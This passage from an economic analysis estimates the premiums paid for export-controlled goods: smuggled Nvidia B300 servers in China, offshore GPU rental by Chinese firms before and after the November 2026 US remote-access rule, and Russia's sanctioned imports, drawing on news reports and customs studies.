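The insiders allegedly received little for the risk they took. Prosecutors say two employees of Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000, together under 1% of the gain, and want five years in prison for each. Someone who would demand $1 million to serve five years in prison, but accepted $84,000 to risk it, was acting as if the chance of prison was about 8%. The bonuses may not have been their whole reward, because prosecutors also accuse one of the two, along with the distributor's general manager and an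 electronics trader, of taking nearly NT$40 million (about $1.3 million) from the distributor through false invoices, according to 聯合新聞網's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*.

The prison sentences may also be light compared with others in the trade. Focus Taiwan reports that the charges are breach of trust and forgery, and Lianhe Zaobao gives the legal maximum as five years. *Co-Founder of Super Micro Arrested for Smuggling* (Small, 2026) reports that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder whom US prosecutors charged in March, faces up to 20 years.

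The American case concerns servers worth $2.5 billion. Liaw had pleaded not guilty by May (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*) and still denied the charges in October (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). By then a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Servers worth more than half a billion dollars allegedly went to China in April and May 2025 alone (Tom's Hardware, *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*). One in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company (The Wire China 2026, *Inside Job*).

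None of these accounts gives a resale margin, but in a trade of that size, compensation for prison risk would add little to the price of each server. Suppose three organisers were certain to be convicted and each wanted $50 million to face 20 years in prison. Spread over $2.5 billion of goods, their $150 million would add 6%, or $33,000 for a server that cost $550,000. Caulkins and Reuter make the same point about drugs. A street dealer's risks are spread over far fewer grams than a smuggler's, so most of the compensation for risk is paid to street dealers.

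#### Refused orders and corporate fines

Some enforcement blocks purchases without causing traders to lose any servers. Gerut describes a US case in which prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy 750 servers, most of them containing restricted chips, for $170 million in October 2023, or about $227,000 each. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. One defendant had allegedly drafted a pitch promising millions in profit per order. Refusals like these waste would-be smugglers' time, but the smugglers don't lose the price of the servers, so s and J in the formula stay almost unchanged. The refusals do reduce the number of servers on sale, and any effect of that on the price is counted in R.

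Companies that might supply smugglers also face fines. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments worth $126 million, Gerut reports. At twice the shipment's value, the fine for a B300 server would be $1.1 million. A company that saw a 10% chance of that fine would need an extra $110,000 per server to make the sale worthwhile. It usually can't openly charge one customer for that risk, so it has good reason to refuse.

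#### Megaspeed

The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore company, involve even larger sums. It bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to media reports cited by The Insider. The Insider also reports that US intelligence agencies consider Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, an agent of China's Ministry of State Security. Bloomberg found a Blackwell Ultra rack at a Chinese site linked to her, so some of those chips may have gone to China, but neither report gives the quantity or price.

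At $550,000 each, $4.8 billion would buy about 8,700 B300 servers, although Megaspeed probably bought other products too. If even a modest share reached China, one intermediary supplied far more than the nine people in Keelung could. Scrutiny of one large supplier could then raise prices market-wide while adding little to the remaining traders' costs. And if a state organised such purchases, which is only an allegation, it might protect or reward its agents directly, so market prices wouldn't include all their compensation for risk.

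### Forward contracts and the reward for breaking them

Most of the servers in the 2026 trade were sold through forward contracts, which set the price before the server is delivered. Li Ling, who works for a chip-services company, told 财经杂志 that a B300 for delivery in 8 to 12 weeks cost $1.35 million (9.06 million yuan) in early August. The price in the 8 September contract was 14% higher, though some of the rise may reflect the contract's shorter delivery time.

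Under the September contract, a seller who delivered late owed the buyer 5% of the contract's value, or 515,000 yuan for one server. A seller who resold the goods to someone else owed 30%, or 3.09 million yuan, and had to return the buyer's payments with interest.

These penalties were too small for a market where prices were rising so fast. In an example Zhou gave the magazine, a seller promises a server for 7 million yuan, and by the time it arrives the spot price is 13 million.

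- If the seller keeps the promise, it receives 7 million yuan.
- If it sells to someone else, it receives 13 million and pays a penalty of 2.1 million, which leaves 10.9 million.

Breaking the contract leaves the seller 3.9 million yuan better off, before the interest it owes. The penalty would have had to be about 86% to remove the incentive.

A seller makes more by defaulting than by delivering whenever the spot price is more than 1.3 times the contract price. For the September contract, that threshold was about 13.4 million yuan, and dealers were already quoting more than 15 million for immediate delivery that month. If the server had arrived on the day of signing, the seller could have sold it at the spot price, paid the buyer 30% of the contract price and made about 1.6 million yuan more than by honoring the contract. The buyer would have to find out about the resale to claim the 30%,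 because otherwise it could prove only that the delivery was late.

Zhou said that the B300s on the spot market were there because sellers had broken forward contracts. If so, the two prices are closely connected. A rising spot price would lead more sellers to default, and their buyers would then have to look for servers on the spot market, pushing its price up again.

The forward price was about 31% below the spot price in September. Buyers who paid in advance and were indifferent between the two were behaving as if they had a 31% chance of losing all their money. Outright fraud would justify so large a discount, but a default followed by the agreed refund and penalty wouldn't, because the buyer would get back more than it had paid. 财经杂志 saw police records from a case in which a middleman took more than 8 million yuan for computer memory and fled abroad, and the buyer bore the loss. Some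 of the discount must also reflect the value of having the server immediately. Still, buyers carry part of the risk, and a firm that signs several forward contracts and receives only some of the servers pays more per working machine than the price in any one contract.

### Is the premium mostly risk pay?

The strongest evidence that the markup compensates traders for risk is that few people in the trade seem to make money. The brokers whom 财经杂志 followed earned little or nothing. If the markup were easy profit, competition should have reduced it.

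The formula may also understate the cost of risk. It covers only traders' average loss, but a person who has borrowed heavily for one shipment will want more than that. Li Ling said that what he called regular channels supplied B300s in lots of at least 128, which would cost about $70 million at the factory price. A 5% chance of losing that much is an average loss of $3.5 million, but few private traders would take the risk for only $3.5 million. Small traders also can't spread the risk of prison over as large a volume as a big operation can.

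But new brokers don't bring any servers to the market. To buy from the manufacturer, a company needs Nvidia's approval, and Nvidia had cut its list of authorised buyers in Asia by more than half. A minimum order of $70 million excludes most other potential buyers. Caulkins and MacCoun expect profits to disappear because entry is easy and takes little capital, but those reasons fit Zhou's part of the business much better than the supply of servers. It is quite possible that brokers earn nothing while the few people who hold servers earn large rents.

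A trader's remark to the New York Post, relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, is consistent with this. He said acquaintances in the business had made about 100 million yuan ($15 million) a month. They could have made that much by selling seven to ten servers a month at November's asking price, but would have needed to sell about 52 at the Keelung margin. The remark is hearsay about other people's earnings, and traders are unlikely to tell a reporter about shipments they lost.

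Drug markets also give reason to doubt that tougher enforcement raises prices much through risk pay alone. Caulkins and Reuter think that an American cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was plausibly more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price of cocaine had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the studies and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices beyond what prohibition itself does, though they warned that the studies were few and had serious problems.

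Drug prices have jumped when something disrupted supply. The price of a pure gram of heroin in Australia rose from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001, and was still $1,500 two years later. Cocaine prices in the United States rose by 50% to 100% at the peak of a shortage that lasted about 18 months in 1989 and 1990. Caulkins and Reuter argue that arrests restrict supply most when a market is young and demand is growing faster than the number of experienced suppliers. The Chinese market for B300s was less than a year old when US prosecutors charged Liaw, and demand for computing power was growing fast.

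### Which explanation fits the 2026 jump?

Between April and November, the price before tax rose by about $1.73 million. Moving from weak to strong enforcement would add about $510,000 to traders' costs, or 30% of the rise. The American price may also have risen, to as much as $800,000, as memory became more expensive. Under strong enforcement, traders must buy more than one server for each one they deliver, so the higher American price could add up to another $460,000 to their costs. That leaves at least $760,000, or 44% of the rise, which only a larger scarcity rent or much heavier losses could explain.

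To earn no rent at November's asking price, traders would need to lose about 75% of their servers if the purchase price was $550,000, or about 65% if it was $800,000. The third Keelung delivery had losses that heavy, but if most deliveries did, the trade would soon run out of people willing to finance it.

The case for a large scarcity rent assumes that buyers paid dealers' spot quotations, which may not have led to many sales. At the price in the September contract, strong enforcement would account for about three-quarters of the markup before tax, and the rest would be rent. The spot price may still be a fair measure of what a desperate buyer would pay for certainty, but the forward price is closer to the cost of getting another server into China.

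If scarcity did cause most of the jump, the rent could last longer than it did for drugs. Smugglers replaced lost cocaine within a year or two because many farmers and rival traffickers could supply more. Only Nvidia designs the B300, and no rival can make a copy that runs the same software at the same speed. If traders' rents shrink, it will more likely be because buyers switch to Chinese accelerators or use B300s remotely in other countries.

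## What do excluded buyers pay to rent computing power abroad?

Chinese firms that rented B300s and similar accelerators abroad before November 2026 seem to have paid about the market rate. Exclusion affected their contract terms more than their rent. In the best-documented case, a large deposit effectively raised the rental price by 5% to 10%, while smuggled servers cost several times the American price. But providers and customers mostly believed that offshore rental was legal, so these rents are a poor guide to what a host would charge for openly breaking a ban.

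### Who rents, and how much

A neocloud is a company that buys accelerators and rents them out. Until November, a neocloud in Malaysia could buy B300s, install them in a local data centre and give a customer in Shenzhen remote access. Large customers usually reserve a whole cluster for several years.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses Malaysian data centres run by Bridge Data Centers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), a repost of Financial Times and Bloomberg reporting. Another Malaysian site serves Alibaba, and GMI Cloud was preparing one in Thailand for Tencent. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent also has a deal with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia.

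Estimates of the market's size depend on what they count. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese firms use about 300 megawatts of AI computing capacity through neoclouds in four Asian countries, according to Asianet Newsable. Timothy Zhao of Goldman Sachs puts all China-linked AI work in Southeast Asia at 500 to 750 megawatts, or 15% to 25% of demand at the region's working data centres, Freedom Bunker reports. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) counted known owners as well as tenants, and estimated that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia was linked to China, or 63% if every unknown tenant was Chinese.

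Freedom Bunker's arithmetic on the Goldman estimate implies slightly under 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the other equipment. At that rate, 300 megawatts would run about 150,000 accelerators. If all were B300s, renting them continuously at the past year's market rates would cost $6 billion to $10 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower because many of the machines are older and long contracts cost less per hour. The Oracle deal alone would need about two-thirds of the 300 megawatts, so either much of the deal hasn't been delivered or SemiAnalysis counted it separately.

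Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. Two-thirds of that overseas demand is in Southeast Asia.

### What the contracts show

The most detailed contract figures come from Japan and Australia. Datasection, a Japanese marketing-technology firm that became a neocloud, signed a $406 million contract with an unnamed customer in July 2025. The Financial Times' sources identified the customer as Tencent, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. To fulfill the contract, Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s in Osaka. A second contract, for $800 million, covered a site in Sydney, where the first 10,000 B300s cost $521 million.

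The hourly price depends on the length of the contracts, which ServerNews gives as three years in one place and five in another. If the Osaka contract covers 5,000 accelerators, Tencent pays about $3.09 per GPU-hour over three years or $1.85 over five. The Sydney figures give nearly the same rates if the $800 million covers only the first 10,000 accelerators. The market rate for a B300 was $4.55 in November 2025, but a long contract for thousands of accelerators should cost less per hour than a short one for a few. Tencent's rates therefore show no premium, though it could still be paying a small one.

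Datasection's costs are better evidence. After paying for the accelerators, it would have $134 million left from the Osaka contract to cover electricity, premises, staff, interest and profit, or about 16% of the hardware's cost per year over three years. The Sydney contract would leave about 11% per year over five years. Neither contract leaves much room for scarcity rent, although Datasection would still own the used machines at the end.

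Tencent accepted a risk that an American tenant wouldn't face, because Datasection can end the agreements if Washington changes its rules on China. Datasection said it could easily find new customers and would at worst have to stop work for "say, a week". If so, it had no reason to give Tencent a discount, and Tencent had little reason to pay more than those other customers would.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, got harsher terms. It agreed to rent a B300 cluster in Indonesia for $150 million and pay about 50% upfront, compared with the typical 15%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It dropped the deal after the US announced its new rule.

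The larger deposit can be expressed as a price premium. Suppose the contract ran for three years and Moonshot paid the balance in equal monthly instalments. Paying 50% at the start instead of 15% would make the contract about 5% more expensive if Moonshot's cost of capital was 10% a year, and about 10% more expensive if it was 20%. Moonshot also stood to lose more if a ban ended the service and the landlord kept the money. A 10% chance of losing the additional $52.5 million would add an expected loss equal to 3.5% of the contract price.

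Moonshot had also discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell accelerators in Europe. Under the proposal, Moonshot would pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, a source told CNBC, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026). If the usual deposit is 15% of the contract, a deposit 30% to 50% larger would be about 20% to 22% and would add 2% or less to the contract's cost. If the source meant 30 to 50 percentage points, the deposit would be 45% to 65%, much like the Indonesian one. None of CNBC's sources said the deal had closed.

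The Jakarta Post attributes the Indonesian deposit to Moonshot's need for computing power. CNBC reports that neoclouds and their lenders want more money early in case the US bans remote access. Both explanations could be true, but the second fits better with landlords asking for a deposit instead of a higher rent, because a deposit protects them if they lose the tenant and rent would stop.

Companies renting out computing power in Southeast Asia also had little power to charge more. Chinese groups were their biggest customers, and one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", Tom's Hardware reports. That changed somewhat in the autumn, when Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. The rule applied only to new deals, so any premium it created would appear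 only in contracts signed late in the year.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced accelerators are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese or other listed firm more than 12 million TPP of computing power. According to the National Law Review, the total can come from one site or several linked ones. About 750 of the older H100s or 223 B300s would reach the limit. Renting that many B300s costs about $14 million a year at November's market rate, so Moonshot's $150 million contract would have been well over the limit at any plausible length.

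The rule still applies when a buyer rents through an intermediary. It also applies when an operator installs the accelerators first and finds a Chinese tenant later, because the change of use itself requires a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also necessary when someone else uses the machines to train a model for a listed firm. The rule exempts capacity used only to run commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, but the firm must file a notice with the bureau.

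Data centres that already served such tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A cloud executive quoted by Freedom Bunker said "no one knows how to apply for this license".

The US separately requires a licence for shipments of accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely places for diversion. This applies whoever the buyer's customers are, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that some sellers go further and refuse to supply neoclouds that would rent any capacity to Chinese companies.

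#### Was it always illegal?

Most outside accounts contradict the US government's position that supplying chips for such rental has been a violation since 2023. The National Law Review writes that the new rule "breaks new regulatory ground", and Jones Day says it closes a gap that had allowed foreign users access. Two weeks before the rule, CNBC reported that existing law gave regulators no broad authority over remote access abroad, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*. In January, the US House had passed a bill to extend export controls to cloud access, which would have been largely unnecessary if they already covered it.

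The government may have a stronger case when a supplier ships accelerators to a site built for a single Chinese tenant, because the 2023 rules already barred shipments meant for Chinese firms. That test is harder to apply to a Chinese firm that rents spare machines from a general cloud. The 90-day window also suggests officials didn't see existing tenants as clear lawbreakers.

Landlords seem to have believed they were complying. Datasection said both the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips, and banks lent large sums against leases to Chinese tenants. Rents agreed before November therefore include little compensation for legal risk. A haven that knowingly hosted training in breach of an international agreement would want higher rents to cover that risk.

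### Did the rule move prices?

We compare rents outside China with rents inside it before and after 19 November. Comparing Chinese and other tenants in the same building would be better, but landlords don't publish those rents. If Chinese tenants have to leave, landlords abroad must find new customers, and rents there should fall. If the departing tenants then look for machines at home, rents in China should rise.

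Outside China, the rent for a B300 rose from $4.55 per GPU-hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 by 24 November, according to Liquid Compute's index, cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. In China, one reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 rents had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, Freedom Bunker reported. If these figures are right, renting a B300 in China became about 18% more expensive relative to renting one abroad.

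There is also direct evidence that the rule pushed machines onto the market. Sellers have offered thousands of B300s since it took effect, and two people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centres with Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). One seller told GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, that it was selling because of the rule. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers were trying to place their excess capacity with American buyers.

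That makes it likely that the rule affected rents, but not that it caused the whole 7% fall. Jain said B300 rents had already been falling during October. The index readings are more than three weeks apart, and the rule came in the last of those weeks. Nvidia's chief executive also resigned that month over his links to a woman connected with Megaspeed, and returned within 11 days.

A 7% fall is also small for this market. Rents for the H100 and B200 dropped about 23% below their January level early in the year, and H200 rents later fell by about a quarter before recovering, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses data from the price tracker Ornn. No new export rule caused either fall.

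Other measures for November differ from Liquid Compute's and from each other. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" B300 price about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's. TradingCenter's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that contract rents fell 10% in a month. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, relaying The Information, a technology news site, gives Ornn's figures and also much larger falls that industry executives described.

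| What was measured | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 outside China, Liquid Compute | End of October to 24 November | −7%, to $7.19 | The Business Times |
| B300, implied price | Week to 28 November | −5.7%, to $10.85 | EconoTimes |
| B200, implied price | Week to 28 November | +4.7%, to $9.52 | EconoTimes |
| B200 on demand, Ornn | 8 to 24 November | −8.8% | NOWnews |
| B300 and GB300 contracts, SemiAnalysis | November | −10% | TradingCenter |
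| Some advanced chips, multi-year contracts, one executive's account | "Recent weeks" | −30% to −40% | NOWnews |
| B300 in China, one reseller's account | Mid-November to 2 December | nearly +10% | Freedom Bunker |

Both B200 figures may be right, because their periods hardly overlap and SemiAnalysis saw a small rebound at the end of the month. An executive at a company that rents computing power reported the steepest falls, but may have been describing a few distressed sellers. Another executive in the same report, Eugene Cheah of Featherless AI, said he had signed three- to five-year Blackwell leases at up to 20% below October's average. According to World Journal, providers of the main indices told TechCrunch, another technology site, that rents had stayed fairly stable, though their data come mostly from neoclouds and leave out much of what the largest cloud companies charge.

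Demand was weakening for reasons unrelated to China. World Journal reports that some AI developers had rented more computing power than they needed and were reselling it, and that spending on AI had stalled. This could explain why rents fell abroad, but not why they rose in China. However, the only evidence for the rise is one reseller's account.

These figures may not apply to a buyer that wants to train a large model. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out Blackwell accelerators, said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising significantly for large, well-connected clusters, according to TradingCenter. He has a financial interest in the price, and no index confirms his claim. Still, the B300s on resale probably came in batches too small or too scattered to replace a training cluster.

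The experiment has also barely started, because existing tenants can keep their machines until at least 17 February and most of the capacity they use hasn't reached other customers. Garcia Herrero notes that the trade truce between the US and China ends on 10 January. Some landlords may be waiting to see whether Washington softens the rule in a new deal. Even if the 90-day window ends as planned, the published indices will show only what permitted tenants pay, and any Chinese firm that stayed on without a licence would have good reason to hide its rent.

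### Why is renting cheaper than the server price implies?

Pan and colleagues reported that in April, when a B300 server cost 7 million yuan in China, renting one on a one-year contract cost up to 190,000 yuan a month. That is about $27,800 a month, or $4.76 per GPU-hour if the server runs all the time.

No American B300 rate was published for April to compare with the Chinese rent. A straight line between Liquid Compute's readings for November 2025 and October 2026 gives about $6, which would make the Chinese rent about 21% cheaper. If the B300's rent instead fell 23% in early 2026, as the B200's did, it would have rented for about $3.50, and the Chinese rent would be 36% higher. Even the highest estimate of the rental premium is less than half the 82% to 86% premium on buying the same server.

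Older chips have often been cheaper to rent in China than in the US. In 2024, small Chinese providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, against about $10 in the US, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*, which relays the Financial Times. Cheaper electricity could explain at most about a quarter of that gap, because the server uses at most about 6.5 kilowatts, which costs about $1 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

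Prices depended partly on the type of provider. Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much as the small firms, and their discounted prices were close to Amazon's. The two companies avoided smuggled chips, while many of the small firms' machines had probably come through the grey market.

In 2026, H100s still rented for less in China than in America. A server in China typically rented for 50,000 to 60,000 yuan a month before rents rose by 20% to 30% between October 2025 and the spring, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). The increase brought rents to between $1.50 and $1.96 per GPU-hour, compared with an American rate of just under $2 at the start of the year. By September the highest rent around Shanghai was 85,000 yuan a month, or $2.17 per GPU-hour, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates,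 H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. The American rate had reached nearly $3 by August, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). China's rents were therefore more than a quarter lower, even though dealers there were asking 3.4 million yuan (about $507,000) for an H100 server, well above Nvidia's old official price.

In China, owners of these newer servers would need far longer than the A100's 17 months to earn back the purchase price from rent, not counting running costs. The H200 figures come from Shanghai Metals Market's *Kunlunxin R200 Quoted at 2,650 Yuan, Domestic Inference Hits Low Price Range*, and the American server prices from Reuters and the Financial Times.

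| Server | Price | Monthly rent | Months to earn back the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, China, April 2026 | 7M yuan | Up to 190,000 yuan | At least 37 |
| H200, China, September 2026 | About 5.4M yuan | 128,000 yuan, five-year lease | 42 |
| H100, China, September 2026 | 3.4M yuan | Up to 85,000 yuan | At least 40 |
| B300, outside China, November 2025 | $500,000 | $26,600 | 19 |
| B300, outside China, October 2026 | $600,000 | $45,100 | 13 |

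Some of the difference comes from comparing long leases in China with rates abroad that assume constant use. A neocloud that rents by the hour has idle machines, and if its B300s were rented 70% of the time, it would need 19 months at October's rates to recover their purchase price, instead of 13. The five-year H200 lease is a reasonable investment, returning about 15% a year before running costs even if the server is worthless at the end. But April's B300 rent came from a one-year contract, and an owner who bought at that month's price would have had to find tenants for at least two more years to recover it.

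#### Rents have a ceiling but no floor

Competition from abroad is probably the main reason that Chinese rents stayed low. A company in Shenzhen that could use a B300 in Malaysia for $5 an hour had no reason to pay a local owner $9. Rents in China therefore couldn't exceed rents abroad by more than a small allowance for slower connections and larger deposits. Server prices in China had no such limit, because a buyer who needed to own a server in China couldn't use one in Malaysia instead.

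Chinese rents could fall below American ones because American companies are unlikely to rent smuggled H100s from small providers in China, and servers without a warranty or papers are hard to export. When China had too many older accelerators, as in 2024, their owners had to cut rents until local customers rented them.

Many buyers had good reasons to own their machines anyway. A military unit can't use a data centre in Malaysia, and other organisations may need to keep their data in China. Owners also keep their machines when Washington changes a rule. So the 82% premium is what the most constrained buyers paid, while firms with a choice rented.

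Speculation widened the gap further. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *910B4 64 units 15,500 South China 5090 up 12%*, the price of an RTX 5090 gaming card in South China rose 12% in about two weeks in September while rents for servers built on it stayed flat, and traders were still stockpiling. Speculators will pay more for a card today if they expect its price to rise next month, but tenants pay only for the work it does this month.

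Doubtful paperwork may lower some rents. One leading Chinese cloud company will rent servers for its own pool only if the owner can show a customs declaration and proof of ownership, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts*. Smuggled B300s can't have a genuine declaration, so their owners must find less careful tenants. But many Chinese technology companies prefer to keep Nvidia hardware off their books, which should push rents up. The low rents suggest that, at least until November, offshore competition lowered rents more than this preference raised them.

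All these tests are rough because Chinese rental data are poor. Liu Xiaolei of Shanghai Metals Market said that deals are scattered, prices are opaque and specifications are inconsistent, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). The agency's index, described in Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026), includes the H100, the A100, the H20, Huawei's Ascend 910B and a gaming card, but not the B300. A Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" to rent as well as to buy. When there is little to rent, a quoted price increase of 10% may understate how hard the machines are to get.

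If foreign competition did hold Chinese rents down, they should rise much further once tenants lose their machines abroad. At the November asking price of 22 million yuan, an owner would have to charge 520,000 to 600,000 yuan a month, or $13 to $15 per GPU-hour, to recover the cost in 37 to 42 months. That is about twice the rate outside China. If Chinese rents stay far below $13 after February, either dealers aren't selling many servers at 22 million yuan, or the people who pay that much are betting on a higher resale price or need a machine they can own.

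## What does Russia pay for technology it is barred from buying?

For most of the war in Ukraine, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for war-critical goods. In 2025, however, its Chinese suppliers charged it about four times as much as they charged their other customers. These figures come from customs records of several years of completed trade rather than from dealers' quotes. But they are average prices for broad categories, and Russia may have bought better or worse goods than other buyers did.

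Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, calculate that by July 2024 Western bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. China, Turkey and India didn't join the bans, so Russia resembles a buyer outside an AI agreement that some large producers have refused to sign. A Chinese company that wants B300s is more tightly excluded, because the chip's only designer must obey American law.

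### How customs records give a premium

Customs forms record what a shipment was worth and how many items it held or how much it weighed. Economists divide one by the other to get a unit value, which they use as a price:

unit value = value of the goods ÷ number of items (or kilograms)

If Russian importers pay $20,000 for 1,000 bearings and other countries' importers pay $10,000 for the same number, the unit values are $20 and $10, and the premium is 100%.

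Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) made this calculation month by month in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, written for the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre. They covered the 50 categories on the "common high priority" list. Sanctioning governments drew up this list to identify the goods Russia most needs for weapons, from microchips to machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so they used the exports that other countries reported.

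Errors such as wrong units are common in trade data. To limit their effect, Risinger and Hilgenstock capped each month's prices at the 90th percentile of world prices, which also lowers correctly recorded high prices. They then averaged the premiums by quantity, which gives most weight to cheap goods shipped in bulk. They warn that the results depend heavily on such choices, and they make no claim about causes.

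Differences in product mix can look like a price premium. Suppose one customs category contains ordinary bearings at $10 and precision bearings at $100. If nine in ten bearings sold elsewhere are ordinary, the average price there is $19. If Russia buys equal numbers of each, it pays $55 on average. The calculated premium is 189%, although every buyer paid the same price for the same bearing. Calculating prices by weight makes this problem worse for machinery, since a better machine needn't be heavier.

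False declarations distort unit values too. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, found signs that many sanctioned goods never reached the destination on their export papers, and weaker signs that exporters had declared some under the wrong product category. A wrong declaration distorts the average price in both the declared category and the correct one. Traders also have reason to declare low prices when a ban applies only above a certain value, as it does for many luxury goods. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, found that Western-brand luxury goods became only 5% more expensive relative to other brands, while goods with both civilian and military uses became 19% more expensive. This may be because traders declared low prices for luxury goods, or because they stopped shipping the most expensive ones.

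### Premiums from 20% to 300%

Risinger and Hilgenstock's two main estimates of Russia's premium differ widely because they use different compliant prices. Compared with China's other customers, Russia pays a premium of around 300% on war-critical goods from China, which supplies at least three-quarters of its imports of these goods. Compared with all importers in the world, Russia's premium across all suppliers has mostly been under 50%. Suppose China's other customers pay $25 for a component, Russia pays China $100, and the average world price is $80. Russia's premium is then 300% by the first measure and 25% by the second.

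The two results can both be right only if Chinese exporters sell these goods to most customers for well below the world price. Many of those exports are presumably simple products, while Russia was replacing German and Dutch ones and probably wanted better models, so some of the 300% could be payment for quality. Russia was also paying China a premium in 2021, before the bans. Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest that Russian industry may have wanted better goods, bought in smaller quantities or had a weaker bargaining position. If, for illustration, the 2021 premium was 100%, a rise to 300% would mean Russia's price had doubled relative to other customers' prices.

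Simola's (2023) Bank of Finland study, *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, compares price changes instead of price levels for military and dual-use goods, which removes any difference in quality that already existed. Between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2023, the median price of Chinese exports of these goods rose 78% for Russia and 12% for other countries. Turkish prices rose 80% for Russia and 19% for others. Relative to other buyers, Russia's prices rose by roughly 59% in China and 51% in Turkey.

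Simola's samples were small, with 34 Chinese product categories and 82 Turkish ones, and most quantities were measured in kilograms. The Chinese result didn't change when she excluded products for which Russia had initially paid very different prices from other buyers. But her method can't detect a change in what Russia ordered after it lost its European suppliers.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study from the French research institute CEPII, covers all of Russia's imports, not just military goods. Its index of Russian import prices rises 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. The study also compares what each country charged Russia for a product with what it charged other destinations for the same product, up to June 2024. By that measure, Russia's prices rose 13% on average, and 122% for strategic goods from countries that hadn't imposed sanctions.

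Exporters received less than half of that 122% increase. The price they charged before freight and insurance rose 45%, and the ratio of the price at the Russian border to that export price rose 53% (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22). Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the second increase to transport and insurance, and conclude that higher profit margins were the main reason for the overall rise in Russia's import prices. They inferred the role of margins by ruling out other causes, without observing anyone's profits.

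A 53% increase seems large for freight, especially on light electronics. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 87%. It comes from comparing the exporter's customs form with the Russian importer's, so it may include a middleman's markup or a false value on either form. Which explanation is right matters to a haven, because a shipping company or a foreign middleman could take more of the buyer's extra payment than the supplier does.

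Chupilkin and colleagues had the most detailed data, about 12 million Russian import records for 2022 alone, many of them with the product's trademark. They compared the prices of Western brands with those of brands from neutral countries, within the same product category and month. Western brands became steadily more expensive relative to neutral ones until mid-2023, when the gap settled at about 25%. The increase was 34% for brands whose owners had announced a complete withdrawal from Russia and 6% for those whose owners were only postponing new investment.

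These percentages understate what exclusion costs Russia, because the neutral brands used for comparison had also become more expensive for Russian buyers, as Simola's figures show.

| Source | Goods | Compared with | Period | Result |
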